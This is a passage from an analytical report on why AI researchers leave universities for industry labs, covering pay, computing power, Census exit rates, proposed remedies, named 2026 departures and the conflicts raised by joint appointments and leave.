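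If the university instead matches the company's computing power and data but does not raise salaries, the theorist's total is 450 and she leaves. The engineer's total is 950, so he stays, although he earns half of what the company would pay him. Someone who knew only that both had left for twice the salary could not tell that a raise would have kept one of them and not the other.

It may also be impossible to divide a departure between its causes. Suppose the engineer valued the company's chips at $120,000 and his freedom at the university at $260,000, with everything else as before. The company's total would be $570,000 and the university's $480,000. The university could keep him by matching either the company's pay or its computing power, so it would be equally correct to say that he left because of pay or because of chips. A statement such as "pay explains 40% of departures" makes little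 sense for people like him.

The rule simplifies by treating the items as separate, when freedom and computing power depend on each other. A professor with twenty chips is free to study how the largest models learn but lacks the means. More computing power would also make her freedom more valuable. Similarly, a company's chips are worth less to a researcher who has to use them for the next product.

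Hedge funds come close to the first thought experiment, because they have long offered new PhDs high pay without the chance to train frontier models. Sternlicht reports that total compensation for a new PhD in a quantitative research job can reach $1 million or more. If only pay mattered, many of the best young AI researchers would probably go there. In the Census data, researchers under 30 who left academia went most often into professional and technical services or the information industry, which include the large technology companies. This is weak evidence that something other than pay attracts them, because hedge funds may have fewer jobs to offer.

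### What universities lack besides salaries

Few of the best-known models come from universities. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Companies could have produced more models because they had more chips or because they had hired more of the people who know how to use them, and the percentage doesn't separate the two. It also measures the output of models, which companies need to sell, rather than ideas.

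The difference in computing power is difficult to measure from outside the companies. The Information, citing a 2026 Stanford report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much computing power they used to train their models or how large their training datasets were. Without these figures, a professor can't work out how many chips she would need to repeat their experiments.

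Universities also lack people to run large experiments. In an interview published by Stanford University (2026), the computer scientist James Landay describes a plan to replace some traditional five-person laboratories with teams of 20 to 30 faculty, students, research engineers, data scientists, programme managers and designers. The university would supply the engineers and computing resources. Universities that want engineers have to compete with companies for them, so the pay gap matters here too. Five engineers at the $180,000 that new computer science doctorates expect in industry would cost $900,000 a year, more than four times the median nine-month salary of a full professor of computing.

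Researchers who don't train models also have this problem, to a lesser degree. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Stanford signed an agreement with Anthropic in the summer of 2026 that gives its students and professors access to Claude. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said that this isn't enough for AI research and that the costs are rising. She said most university leaders share the worry and that the budget question has no easy answer. An economist who wants to run a model millions of times for a study may find it easier to do so at the company that owns the model.

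### What professors and deans say

Soule says computing power, data and the prospect of stock market listings draw professors to the labs. A listing lets employees sell shares, so her list includes both pay and resources. As a reason to stay at a university, she names the freedom to pursue research over long periods without pressure for quick commercial results. Her view closely matches the choice rule, although she doesn't say how much weight each factor should get. Stanford's communications staff disputed that the departures do harm and said that ties with industry complement the school's mission.

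Berkeley's Joey Gonzalez said it would be hard to give up industry's resources, and he expects most of his colleagues who joined labs on sabbatical to stay there, according to 张. Hoffman, the Chicago chair who lost a student to ByteDance, told Sternlicht that "the biggest thing to me is the salaries."

Gonzalez and Hoffman may both be right, because they are talking about different people. Hoffman was describing PhD students, who live on stipends of about $40,000 a year. A high six-figure offer is more than ten times that, and it can pay off debts or buy a house. A full professor already earns around $200,000 and often has a group and a research programme that need equipment, so a large cluster of chips may matter more to her than another million dollars. If so, pay should matter most early in a career and computing power should matter more later. None of the studies described so far has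 tested this.

Some people would refuse almost any offer. Luís Amaral, a professor at Northwestern, told Sternlicht that he was "really concerned" that AI companies had oversold their models and that their strategies would do great damage to society and the environment. Anasse Bari of New York University said he had received many offers from industry but that his university commitments came first. They resemble the scientists in the example by Aghion and colleagues who would not join a company at any wage and so do not appear in wage data.

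All of these people still work at universities, and most of them are explaining why somebody else left. Deans and department chairs also have reasons to stress one cause over another. A dean who blames a lack of computing power is arguing for funding that a government or donor might provide, while one who blames pay is asking for raises that her own historians and chemists would resent. Researchers who leave might find it more dignified to cite computing power than pay. Statements like these help identify which considerations matter to people, but not how much each one matters.

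### Why the timing of pay rises does not settle it

The timing of departures does not show whether pay or computing power drew researchers away, because departures, pay and computing power all rose at about the same time. Akcigit and colleagues describe three developments that came together around 2012. Researchers had ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images released in 2009. Graphics chips had made it practical to train much larger neural networks. And companies had begun to build computing systems to train them, such as the cluster of about 16,000 processors at Google Brain, a research team that Google set up in 2011. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, companies saw what the combination could do and started to compete for the few people who understood it.

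On this account, computing power is one cause of high pay, because the same idea saves more money on a bigger cluster. By the logic of compensating wage differences, if researchers love working with large clusters, the companies that own them should be able to pay less, just as universities pay less because they offer freedom. The account helps explain why these companies pay more, since competition for people who can use the chips well outweighs any discount.

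A second change came around 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Among academic AI researchers under 40, the share who moved each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to other firms stayed flat. This is consistent with researchers moving for computing power, because the transformer improved so much with scale. But it is equally consistent with their moving for money, because large technology companies also paid well and had valuable stock to offer. The Census data record each person's earnings but not their access to chips, and statistical adjustment can't make up for the missing data.

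Separating the effects of pay and computing power would require a case in which one changed without the other. A public computing programme could provide one if the funding agency scores applications and gives computing time to those above a cutoff. Researchers just above and just below the cutoff will be very similar, apart from their access to chips. Comparing how many in each group leave for industry in the next few years would show how much computing power matters at a given level of pay. Miserocchi and colleagues used accepted and rejected conference papers in much the same way to study recruitment. A sudden fall in the value of technology shares would test the effect of pay, provided that the companies kept their chips.

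### Matching pay

Each proposed remedy for the loss of researchers is based on a belief about why they leave, so its results help test that belief. The most direct remedy is to pay academics more. If pay is the main reason researchers leave, fewer should leave when universities raise it.

Raising every academic AI researcher's salary would be an expensive way to find out whether higher pay would keep them in universities. By the early 2020s about 3.4% of them moved to industry each year, or roughly 400 of the 12,000 in the Census data. An extra $50,000 for all 12,000 would cost $600 million a year. If it halved departures, universities would keep about 200 more people in the first year at a cost of $3 million each, because most of the money would go to people who were staying anyway. The cost per person would fall if those 200 stayed for many years.

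Universities can save money by matching only the offers that professors receive, but this gives every professor a reason to look for an offer, and some will prefer the one they get. Universities have not come close to matching the best offers, so nobody knows whether higher academic pay would keep the most sought-after researchers.

Johns Hopkins University is spending $2 billion over five years on a Data Science and AI Institute, with plans to add more than 100 tenure-track professors and 750 PhD students. Anton Dahbura, who directs the university's Information Security Institute, told Sternlicht in 2025 that the new institute had received "hundreds" of applications for its professorships. Plenty of qualified people evidently still want academic jobs, which supports the view that a shortage of posts has been part of the problem. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants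 had turned down a frontier lab, or how many of the professors will still be there in ten years.

### Public computing power and open models

If a lack of chips drives people out, governments can help without raising salaries. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing power and access to data may matter as much for innovation as traditional research subsidies. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives academics time on public machines and on equipment from companies. Such programmes have to choose between helping many people a little and a few people a lot. A facility with 10,000 chips that shares them equally among 500 research groups gives each group 20. That helps a doctoral student in a poorly equipped department, but it won't stop the engineer in the table above from leaving.

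Switzerland concentrated its computing power on a single project. In September 2025 its two federal technology institutes, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published the model, the training code and a full account of the data. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. People on the project earned academic salaries, but they had access to far more chips than an ordinary university group and were free to publish everything. Under the choice rule, Switzerland raised the value of computing power and freedom and left pay unchanged.

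Apertus is a large model that public institutions built from scratch, and other researchers can study how it was trained. The project was not designed to measure why researchers leave, so finding out whether it helped Switzerland keep them would require following the people who worked on it for several years and comparing them with similar researchers who did not. The project could also make its members more likely to leave, because companies pay for experience in training a 70-billion-parameter model.

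Stanford's plan for large teams relies on the same belief about resources, but adds professional engineers. In May 2026, Landay was still describing it as something to build, so it has no track record yet. A university on its own can't provide as much computing power as a frontier lab. The more realistic hope is to narrow the gap enough that freedom makes up for the rest.

### Paying for openness

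Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wants to persuade researchers to stay in academia and publish. In June 2025 he pledged $100 million of his own money to a new research institute called Laude. *Databricks, Perplexity co-founder pledges $100M on new fund for AI researchers* (Bort, 2025) describes Laude as closer to a fund than a laboratory, with investments that work rather like grants. Its board includes the Berkeley computer scientist Dave Patterson. Konwinski told The Information that open research needs to survive for "fundamental, societal-level, defend-democracy reasons." He cited the transformer paper as an example of what such research can do, because Google's researchers published it openly and Google's rivals then built on it.

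Konwinski's fund would work best on people who already care about openness but lack the money to pursue it. Sauermann and Roach found evidence that such people exist, including many who consider themselves among the most able. The fund is large for academic research, enough to pay the median salary of more than 150 assistant professors for five years. But it is small beside the labs' budgets, and less than half of the package that Meta reportedly gave Matt Deitke. Its grants can pay for equipment and research time, but a researcher still has to find a permanent job when one ends. The coverage of the institute includes the pledge and its aims, but no count of researchers who stayed in a university because of it.

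Another proposal would focus on junior researchers and on credit for public work. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) write in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that technical experts on more modest salaries may reconsider their careers when they see the payouts a few stars receive. If they are right, a university gains more by raising the pay of many young researchers than by trying to outbid Meta for one famous professor.

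New computer science PhDs expect a median salary of $70,000 as postdocs and $180,000 in industry. An extra $40,000 would close more than a third of that gap, and a department could offer it to 25 postdocs for $1 million a year. The same $1 million wouldn't cover the difference between the top-1% pay thresholds in academia and industry for a single professor. The extra pay would also reach people at the age when they are most likely to leave. It would do little to keep researchers who want to train frontier models, or postdocs who see no permanent post after their contract.

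One remedy is for hiring and promotion committees to give more credit for datasets, software and safety tests that anyone can use. Sauermann and Roach found that scientists wanted more pay to give up publishing when they valued recognition and contributing to society. More recognition for open work should therefore raise the salary that a company has to offer to attract them. It would not affect the large group who would give up publishing for no extra pay. Universities could start on this sooner than on any of the other remedies because it needs no new budget.

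## Who leaves universities and where they go

The case for raises, public chips or more credit for open work depends partly on how many researchers leave universities and who they are. In the Census data, about one in thirty academic AI researchers moved to industry each year by the early 2020s, and most of them were under 40. Those data stop in 2021, and the evidence since then comes mainly from surveys of new PhDs and journalists' lists of professors who have left.

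### What counts as a brain drain

A *brain drain* is a lasting net loss of skilled researchers from one group of employers to another. The phrase first referred to scientists who emigrated, and some still measure it by country. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a 2026 study of researchers with papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS, puts the United States' net gain in 2025 at 2,145 researchers and China's net loss at 1,729. Measuring a brain drain from universities similarly requires counting how many researchers leave for companies, subtracting those who return, and waiting a few years to see whether the loss lasts.

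Counting the authors of papers can give a misleading picture of where researchers work, because anyone who stops submitting papers drops out of the sample. In the Carnegie ranking of institutions, Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Google may have lost researchers, or its researchers may have published less. Payroll records avoid this problem because they include researchers who don't publish.

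A department that loses a professor to Google and hires another from Microsoft has no net loss of faculty. Universities' share of AI researchers can also fall while the number they employ grows. Akcigit and colleagues report that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

| Period | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
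| 2005–2009 | 6,900 | 6,000 |
| 2010–2014 | 12,000 | 8,200 |
| 2015–2019 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 2020–2021 | 22,500 | 12,000 |

Universities ended with three times as many AI researchers as they started with, while companies ended with more than six times as many. Growth in both columns looks slower at the end partly because the last period covers only two years.

Moves from universities account for about a quarter of the growth in industry's AI research workforce, or less if some of the researchers later went back. Industry gained about 10,500 researchers between the early 2010s and 2020. Universities employed about 10,000 on average over those ten years, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of them left for industry each year, which amounts to roughly 2,800 moves. Most of the other researchers industry gained must have published their first paper while working at a company, come from abroad, or been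 doctoral students whose stipends don't appear in payroll records.

### How many leave each year

Akcigit and colleagues count an academic as having left if she worked for a university in one of the previous three quarters and now has her main job elsewhere. The yearly rate of leaving rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. The rate varies much more by age than by year.

| Share leaving for industry in a year | 2001 | 2010 | 2021 |
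|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The two rates for 2021 average out to 3.4% if about 42% of academic AI researchers are under 40, which would mean about four out of five leavers are under 40.

These rates add up over a career. If 3.4% of the remaining academics leave each year, about 29% have left after ten years (1 − 0.966¹⁰). At 6.6% a year about half have left, and at the older group's 1.1% about a tenth have.

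The calculation assumes that everyone of the same age is equally likely to leave. Suppose half of the under-40s would never leave and the other half leave at 13.2% a year. The average rate in the first year would still be 6.6%, but only 38% would have left after ten years, because fewer of the people willing to leave would remain each year. Some researchers also return. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry within five years of leaving. If the other 30% all went back to universities, a ten-year loss of 29% would shrink to about 20%.

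The rate for under-40s also includes both professors and students, because many doctoral students have published a paper and are paid by a university as teaching or research assistants. A student who publishes, graduates and joins Google therefore counts as an academic who left, although her only academic job was part of her training.

Graduating doctoral students could account for much of the rate among under-40s. Suppose one in five under-40s is a doctoral student, a third of these students graduate each year, and 62% of the graduates go to industry. Then about 21% of the students leave for industry each year, which accounts for 4.1 of the 6.6 percentage points. The yearly rate for postdocs and young professors would be only about 3%. The study doesn't separate students from postdocs and young professors, so it doesn't show how fast universities are losing young professors. The rate for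 people over 40, few of whom are students, is a better guide to the loss of established faculty. It has almost doubled since 2001 but is still low.

### Where they go

Academics under 40 who leave universities increasingly go to incumbents, meaning firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The rise began around 2017 and amounted to 46%. By the end of the period, about six in ten of these young academics went to incumbents.

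Some of the increase may only reflect Google's age. The company started in 1998, so it turned 20 in 2018. If the economists measure a firm's age when the researcher arrives, a move to Google would count as a move to a younger firm in 2016 but to an incumbent in 2019. Facebook, now Meta, started in 2004 and would count as a younger firm throughout the data, alongside startups with ten employees. The figures therefore can't show how many researchers went to the large technology companies as a group.

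Academics over 45 who left universities rarely joined the information industry and tended to move into health care. A medical imaging specialist who leaves for a hospital raises the exit rate as much as one who leaves for OpenAI, so the rate includes departures that AI companies' pay does not explain.

The median age of AI researchers in companies fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at about 42. Women's share rose from 16% to 29% in universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Men may leave universities more often than women, or universities may hire more women than companies do. The study reports exit rates by age but not by sex, so it can't show which.

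Immigrants make up a growing share of industry's AI researchers. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the share born in the United States fell from 51% to 45%, and the share born in China rose from 15% to 19%. The number of American-born researchers still grew by about 4,300 because the workforce more than doubled. Industry also gained about 2,300 researchers born in China and 1,200 born in India.

### Are the most cited researchers the likeliest to go?

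A university might care more about losing its best young scientist than about losing five others, a difference that headcounts don't reflect. Jurowetzki and colleagues, in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), used bibliographic data to predict who would move to industry. They found that young, highly cited AI researchers were 100 times as likely to move the following year as colleagues with an average citation record. Science Times (2026), which reports that the analysis covered nearly seven million papers, concludes from this result that the most productive people are leaving first.

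The ratio compares highly cited researchers about five years into their careers with ten-year veterans who have average citations. The groups differ in both citations and experience, so the ratio doesn't mean that a highly cited researcher is 100 times as likely to leave as an ordinary one of the same age.

The hundredfold ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. The veterans' chance of moving in a given year can be at most 1%, because the stars' chance can't exceed 100%. If the veterans' chance is 0.1%, the stars' chance is 10%, and nine out of ten stars would still be at their universities a year later. With 50 stars and 5,000 average veterans, five people from each group would leave, so the stars would make up half of the departures despite being about 1% of the people.

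In the Census data, academics who went to industry published an average of 2.1 papers a year two years before moving, compared with 3.4 for academics who went to another university. About two thirds of each group published anything at all. These figures don't contradict the prediction, because citations and papers measure different things, and universities probably recruit professors who are more senior and better published than most. But they are a reason to doubt that companies simply take the most productive researchers. Many of the people companies hire are early in their careers and have a few papers that other researchers noticed.

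### Where new doctorates go

When a new PhD goes straight to a company, universities lose a potential faculty member rather than a current one. These choices still matter a great deal, because departments recruit most of their future professors from the same pool of graduates.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that all of the increase went to academia. This reversed a shift towards industry that had lasted about a decade. According to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the index, industry employed 62.75% of new AI PhDs in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, while academia employed 31.59%.

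These percentages imply that industry hired about the same number of new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, although the index describes industry's share as flat. For every 100 new AI PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024. Industry hired 77 of the 100 and 62.75% of the 122, which is also about 77. The additional 22 went elsewhere, during the years when pay at the top rose fastest. High pay for a few people evidently did not draw a larger share of each class into industry.

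It is less clear why the extra graduates chose academia. Some may have preferred it, and others may have wanted a company job but failed to get one, since technology companies laid off many staff in 2022 and 2023. Academic jobs at this stage are also often postdocs, which researchers may leave for industry two years later.

The newest figures cover all of computing, not just AI. The Computing Research Association found that industry was still the top destination for 2025 graduates of US departments, and that its share had grown to 61.7%. That is close to the 2024 figure for AI, so AI graduates no longer stand out from other computer scientists as they did in 2022. Both sets of figures depend on departments answering the survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives the average response rate of US institutions as 73%.

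### The departures of 2026

Companies have been hiring well-known AI professors for about fifteen years. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business. In 2026 the press began listing departures, and The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who left that year.

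The Information has published names, which 张 summarises:

- Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July.
- Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in the same month.
- Maissam Barkeshli, a theoretical physicist, joined Anthropic, also in July.
- Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical.

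The summary's list omits Dawn Song, a prominent computer security researcher who joined Meta, according to a June headline on the same Chinese news site.

The best-known academic to leave was Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in July 2026, and announced minutes later that he would work on safety at OpenAI. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and a machine learning lab the best place to work on it. The year before, he had co-written a paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, adds that Tsimerman had stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of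 mathematics.

Neither account mentions pay as a reason. OpenAI presumably pays him far more than Toronto did, but he had already turned his research towards AI, and a university couldn't have let him work inside a frontier lab, whatever it paid him. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, thought the company would waste his talent and compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager."

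Economists have moved too. Tiku describes Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, who joined Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who both joined Anthropic. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University. The News International reports that Jones and his colleague Andrew Hall are both away from Stanford's business school this year. In law and policy, two academics explain in Frazier's article why they turned the labs down, and say that friends and colleagues have left posts at their own universities, Stanford and Texas.

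Most of these people would not appear in the Census exit rates even if the data reached 2026, because the study covers only AI specialists. Tsimerman, for example, is known for his work in number theory and geometry. The rates therefore miss the spread of company hiring into other departments, where professors usually earn less than computer scientists and a company's offer may be a bigger raise.

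The lists are skewed towards well-known researchers because journalists are more likely to notice a Fields medallist leaving than a postdoc. Without a list for 2019 or 2023 made in the same way, the count of 22 can't show whether departures are speeding up. Several people on the lists, including Tsimerman and the economists, are on leave and may return.

### Whether universities can replace them

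Twenty-two professors are about 0.2% of the 12,000 academic AI researchers in the Census data, and far fewer than the roughly 400 who left for industry each year before ChatGPT. Those who think the alarm is excessive can also point out that only 7.5% of the faculty whom computing departments lost in 2025 went to companies, and that departments filled most of their vacancies for assistant professors.

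The best-paid 1% of the roughly 12,000 academic AI researchers are about 120 people. If all 22 people who left had belonged to this group, it would have lost 18% of its members in a year. The actual share is lower because some of the 22 aren't AI researchers, but a university that has lost its leading expert on language models will care more about this small group than about all 12,000.

Replacing people maintains a department's size but not necessarily its quality. In a hypothetical university with 100 young researchers, ten are highly cited. Each year five of the 100 leave and the university hires five replacements, one in ten of whom becomes highly cited. On average, the university still has ten highly cited researchers after two years if departures are random, but only one if everyone who leaves is highly cited. Real departures fall between these extremes. The prediction by Jurowetzki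 and colleagues suggests that they are far from random, and the Census data on papers suggest that they are some way from the worst case.

A new assistant professor can take over a lecture course within months, but needs years to win grants and build a research group. Universities can therefore replace a professor's teaching more easily than her research, and a young researcher more easily than an established one.

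The supply of candidates is good at the moment because computing departments are awarding record numbers of doctorates and more AI graduates are choosing academia. But new enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. That year's entrants would graduate around 2030 or 2031, so departments will probably have fewer candidates then. Applicants from abroad outnumber American ones by more than four to one, so stricter visa rules could also reduce the supply.

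Universities may want fewer computer science professors. In 2025, new enrolments in computer science fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees and 10.3% for master's degrees. When student numbers were rising fast, a department that lost a professor to Google had a strong case for replacing them. With fewer students and less income from fees, a dean may leave the post empty, making the loss permanent.

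## Joint appointments, leave and independence

Some professors work for AI companies without resigning from their universities. They may split the week between the two employers, take a year or two of leave, or advise a company for a fee. Supporters see these arrangements as a way for universities to partly retain professors who would otherwise leave for higher pay. Critics doubt that professors can serve their students well, or judge a company fairly, while that company pays most of their income.

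### Four ways of working for a company

A professor with a joint appointment works for both the university and the company, while one on leave works only for the company and the university holds her post open. A consultant keeps a full-time university job and does some paid work for the company. In a full departure, she resigns from the university. The table shows the usual terms, though contracts vary a good deal.

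| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who supervises the doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | Both employers | Each employer owns the work done for it | The professor, in fewer hours |
| Leave | The company, unless the university pays for a sabbatical | The company | Often a colleague, sometimes the professor informally |
| Consulting | The university pays a salary and the company a fee | The company owns what she makes for it, the university the rest | The professor |
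| Full departure | The company | The company | A new supervisor |

Ownership of ideas is hardest to settle in a joint appointment, because the researcher thinks about similar problems in both jobs. If she has an idea at Google on Thursday and tests it with a student at her university on Friday, both employers have a claim to it.

University rules on outside work fit consulting best because they are written for professors whose main employer is the university. Many American universities let full-time professors spend about a day a week on such work and require them to disclose what they earn from it.

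### What the labs offered in the 2010s

Sternlicht reports that before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time so they could continue teaching and training graduate students. Facebook (now Meta) called its version "dual affiliation". According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), the company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into such roles. Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook and kept his professorship at New York University. Facebook said it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty so as not to deplete it.

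Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor, spent most of his time at Facebook while still advising students at the university. He told Axios that researchers at the company set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected poorly on it. They also spent less time seeking grants and had far more data and computing power.

Ben Recht, another Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post that dual affiliation harmed students and held back research. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggested splitting a professor's time 50-50 instead of 80-20. The critics Axios interviewed wanted companies to fund professorships, fellowships and grants at universities instead.

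Professors disagree about whether joint appointments have become rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht in 2025 that they had, because companies were "offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment". Other professors told her that nothing had changed. Michael Parekh's newsletter *The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes press reports in which several academics said such posts were increasingly common, although Stanford was less willing than some universities to share its professors.

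None of them gives a count, and they may all be right. If labs made 20 offers to professors in 2015 and let ten of them keep a university post, and made 100 offers in 2025 and let 20 do so, joint appointments would have doubled while the share of offers that included one fell from half to a fifth. Bari's explanation also makes economic sense, because a company that pays a researcher $2 million a year gives up $400,000 worth of her time each year if she spends one day a week on campus.

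### What payroll records show about second jobs

Akcigit and colleagues studied second jobs among AI researchers whose best-paid job was at a university. An average of 9.9% of these researchers held more than one job from 2001 to 2016, compared with 11.5% from 2017 to 2021. The share of earnings that came from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Among scientists in all fields, the rate of second jobs did not change, and the share of income from second jobs stayed at about 5%.

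If the income shares cover all academic AI researchers, not only those with second jobs, the average second job paid about 64% of an average researcher's total earnings in the earlier period and 66% in the later one. Most of the increase in the income shares would then come from more researchers taking second jobs.

Both figures are undercounts, mainly because payroll records leave out consulting fees. The rule about the best-paid job hides other people. Consider a professor who earns $200,000 from her university and also works for Google:

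- If Google pays her $150,000 as an employee, she counts as an academic with a second job.
- If Google pays her the same $150,000 as a consultant, she counts as an academic with one job.
- If Google pays her $300,000 as an employee, she counts as an industry researcher.

A professor like LeCun, who spent four days a week at Facebook, would almost certainly fall into the last group. As company pay rises, joint appointments therefore show up in the data as departures instead of second jobs, even if the professor still teaches every week. The count of second jobs can also overstate work at AI companies, because it includes jobs like evening teaching at another college.

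### Is a shared professor better than a lost one?

The case for sharing depends on several claims:

1. The professor would resign if the university refused to share her.
2. The time she still gives the university is worth having.
3. What she learns at the company makes that time more valuable.
4. She won't resign later anyway.
5. Her company work doesn't harm her students or make her less useful to the public.

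Whether a university should share a professor with a company depends heavily on how likely she is to resign if it refuses. Suppose she is worth 100 to the university full-time and 20 if she spends four days a week at the company. If there is a 70% chance that she resigns, refusing is worth 30 on average, which is still better than sharing. Sharing is better only when the chance is above 80%. Under Etzioni's even split, she is worth 50 to the university, so sharing is better once the chance passes 50%.

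If company experience raised the value of her half-time work from 50 to 70, a chance of just over 30% would be enough. Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers with both university and company affiliations, notes that companies can give academics data, engineers and technical problems they might never otherwise come across, but can also steer research towards applied problems that suit the company.

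The threshold rises if the university can easily replace her. If a replacement is worth 50, the university gets at least 50 on average by refusing to share her, so an even split is better only if she brings something back from the company. This calculation leaves out the half of her salary that the university saves, which could pay for some extra teaching.

For most established professors, the chance of resigning is far below these thresholds. Labs offered joint appointments to established academics, and only about 1.1% of academic AI researchers over 40 moved to industry in 2021. A professor with an offer from Facebook is much more likely to leave than a typical colleague, but a dean who agrees to every request for a joint appointment will share many people who would have stayed anyway.

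Second jobs and departures both rose after 2017, so sharing researchers with industry did not stop the outflow. Sharing may still have kept departures lower than they would otherwise have been, since rising pay would have increased both.

### Whether people return from leave

Professors on leave give the university none of their time, but their leave has an end date. Stanford allows tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International. It allows longer leave for government jobs, as it did when Condoleezza Rice, its former provost, became Secretary of State. A professor who used the whole private-sector allowance could spend ten years of a 35-year career at companies without giving up tenure.

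The rule suggests that Stanford would rather have professors take full leave for a limited time than work part-time indefinitely. It is also more generous toward public service than private work, perhaps because a government salary gives professors little reason to leave for good.

A company's pay gives people a reason to stay. Suppose a lab offers a professor $4 million in shares, paid in equal instalments over four years. Her university's two-year leave limit is unrelated to the share schedule, but if she returns when her leave ends, she gives up $2 million.

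Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley, who expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, stressed computing power instead. In 张's summary, he describes an ideal cycle in which academics go to companies, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and come back to teach them. He doubts the cycle will continue. His remarks appear in *Universities Fret as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind Lure Their Professors* (Bratton, 2026).

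One leave has already ended as he predicts. Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois, was on leave at Anthropic. In March 2026, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), a philosophy blog post, announced that he would leave Illinois that autumn to stay at Anthropic. Most of the other 2026 leaves are too recent to judge. The economist Chad Jones, for example, could stay at Anthropic until 2028 under Stanford's rule.

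Older data point the same way as Gonzalez, though less strongly than they seem to. The 70% of movers who had not left industry within five years include new graduates and postdocs, who had no post to return to. Tenured professors on leave do have one, so their return rate is probably higher. However, the data describe moves made before companies offered today's pay.

A university that expects a professor to return from leave usually hires temporary teachers instead of searching for a successor. If Gonzalez is right, a two-year leave often just delays the replacement by two years. A department would then do better to treat a leave at a frontier lab as a likely resignation and start searching at once, at the risk of having one professor too many if she returns.

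### When a supervisor has signed a confidentiality agreement

Suppose a doctoral student is investigating whether a cheap training method works on large models. Her supervisor spends four days a week at a frontier lab and has promised not to reveal its unpublished results. He learns at the lab that the method fails on models above a certain size.

A supervisor who also works for a company may know a confidential result that his student is trying to find. If he says nothing, she may spend a year rediscovering it. If he steers her towards another topic, he can't tell her why, and he may still be breaking his promise of confidentiality. If he stops supervising the project, she loses the person who knows most about it. Even an honest and generous supervisor would face this choice. Disclosure rules don't help the student much, because the university learns who pays her supervisor but not what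 he isn't allowed to say.

The student could use the lab's chips herself, but the lab might then want to review her paper before she submits it. A six-month embargo, like those Stanford HAI describes at Google DeepMind, would take up a tenth of a five-year doctorate, and another group could publish the same result in the meantime.

Some of these problems may soon arise at Stanford. Before Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. According to 张, it was unclear whether Koyejo would continue teaching or take full leave. If he still supervises work on open models, he will have to keep Meta's unpublished methods out of his advice.

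Students who join the company where their supervisor works can hear what the supervisor knows. According to reporting quoted in Parekh's newsletter, Meta sometimes offers students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv a place at FAIR while they study for a doctorate at a local university. Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the paper on Meta's first Llama model, studied this way. Their doctorates depended on Meta's willingness to publish, which a student starting on the same terms today would have less reason to count on.

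Universities could reduce the harm from joint appointments by giving each student a second supervisor without company ties, and by agreeing in advance which topics the professor will avoid. Avoiding topics works for a professor who studies several subjects, but it is much harder if the company hired them for the subject they teach.

### Who is left to examine the companies

Independent scrutiny means that people whose jobs don't depend on a company check what it says about its products. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities can't compete with private laboratories in building the most advanced systems and should concentrate on judging research, keeping it reproducible and counterbalancing private interests. They also note that companies' growing secrecy makes it harder for universities to question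 or reproduce the systems that science increasingly relies on.

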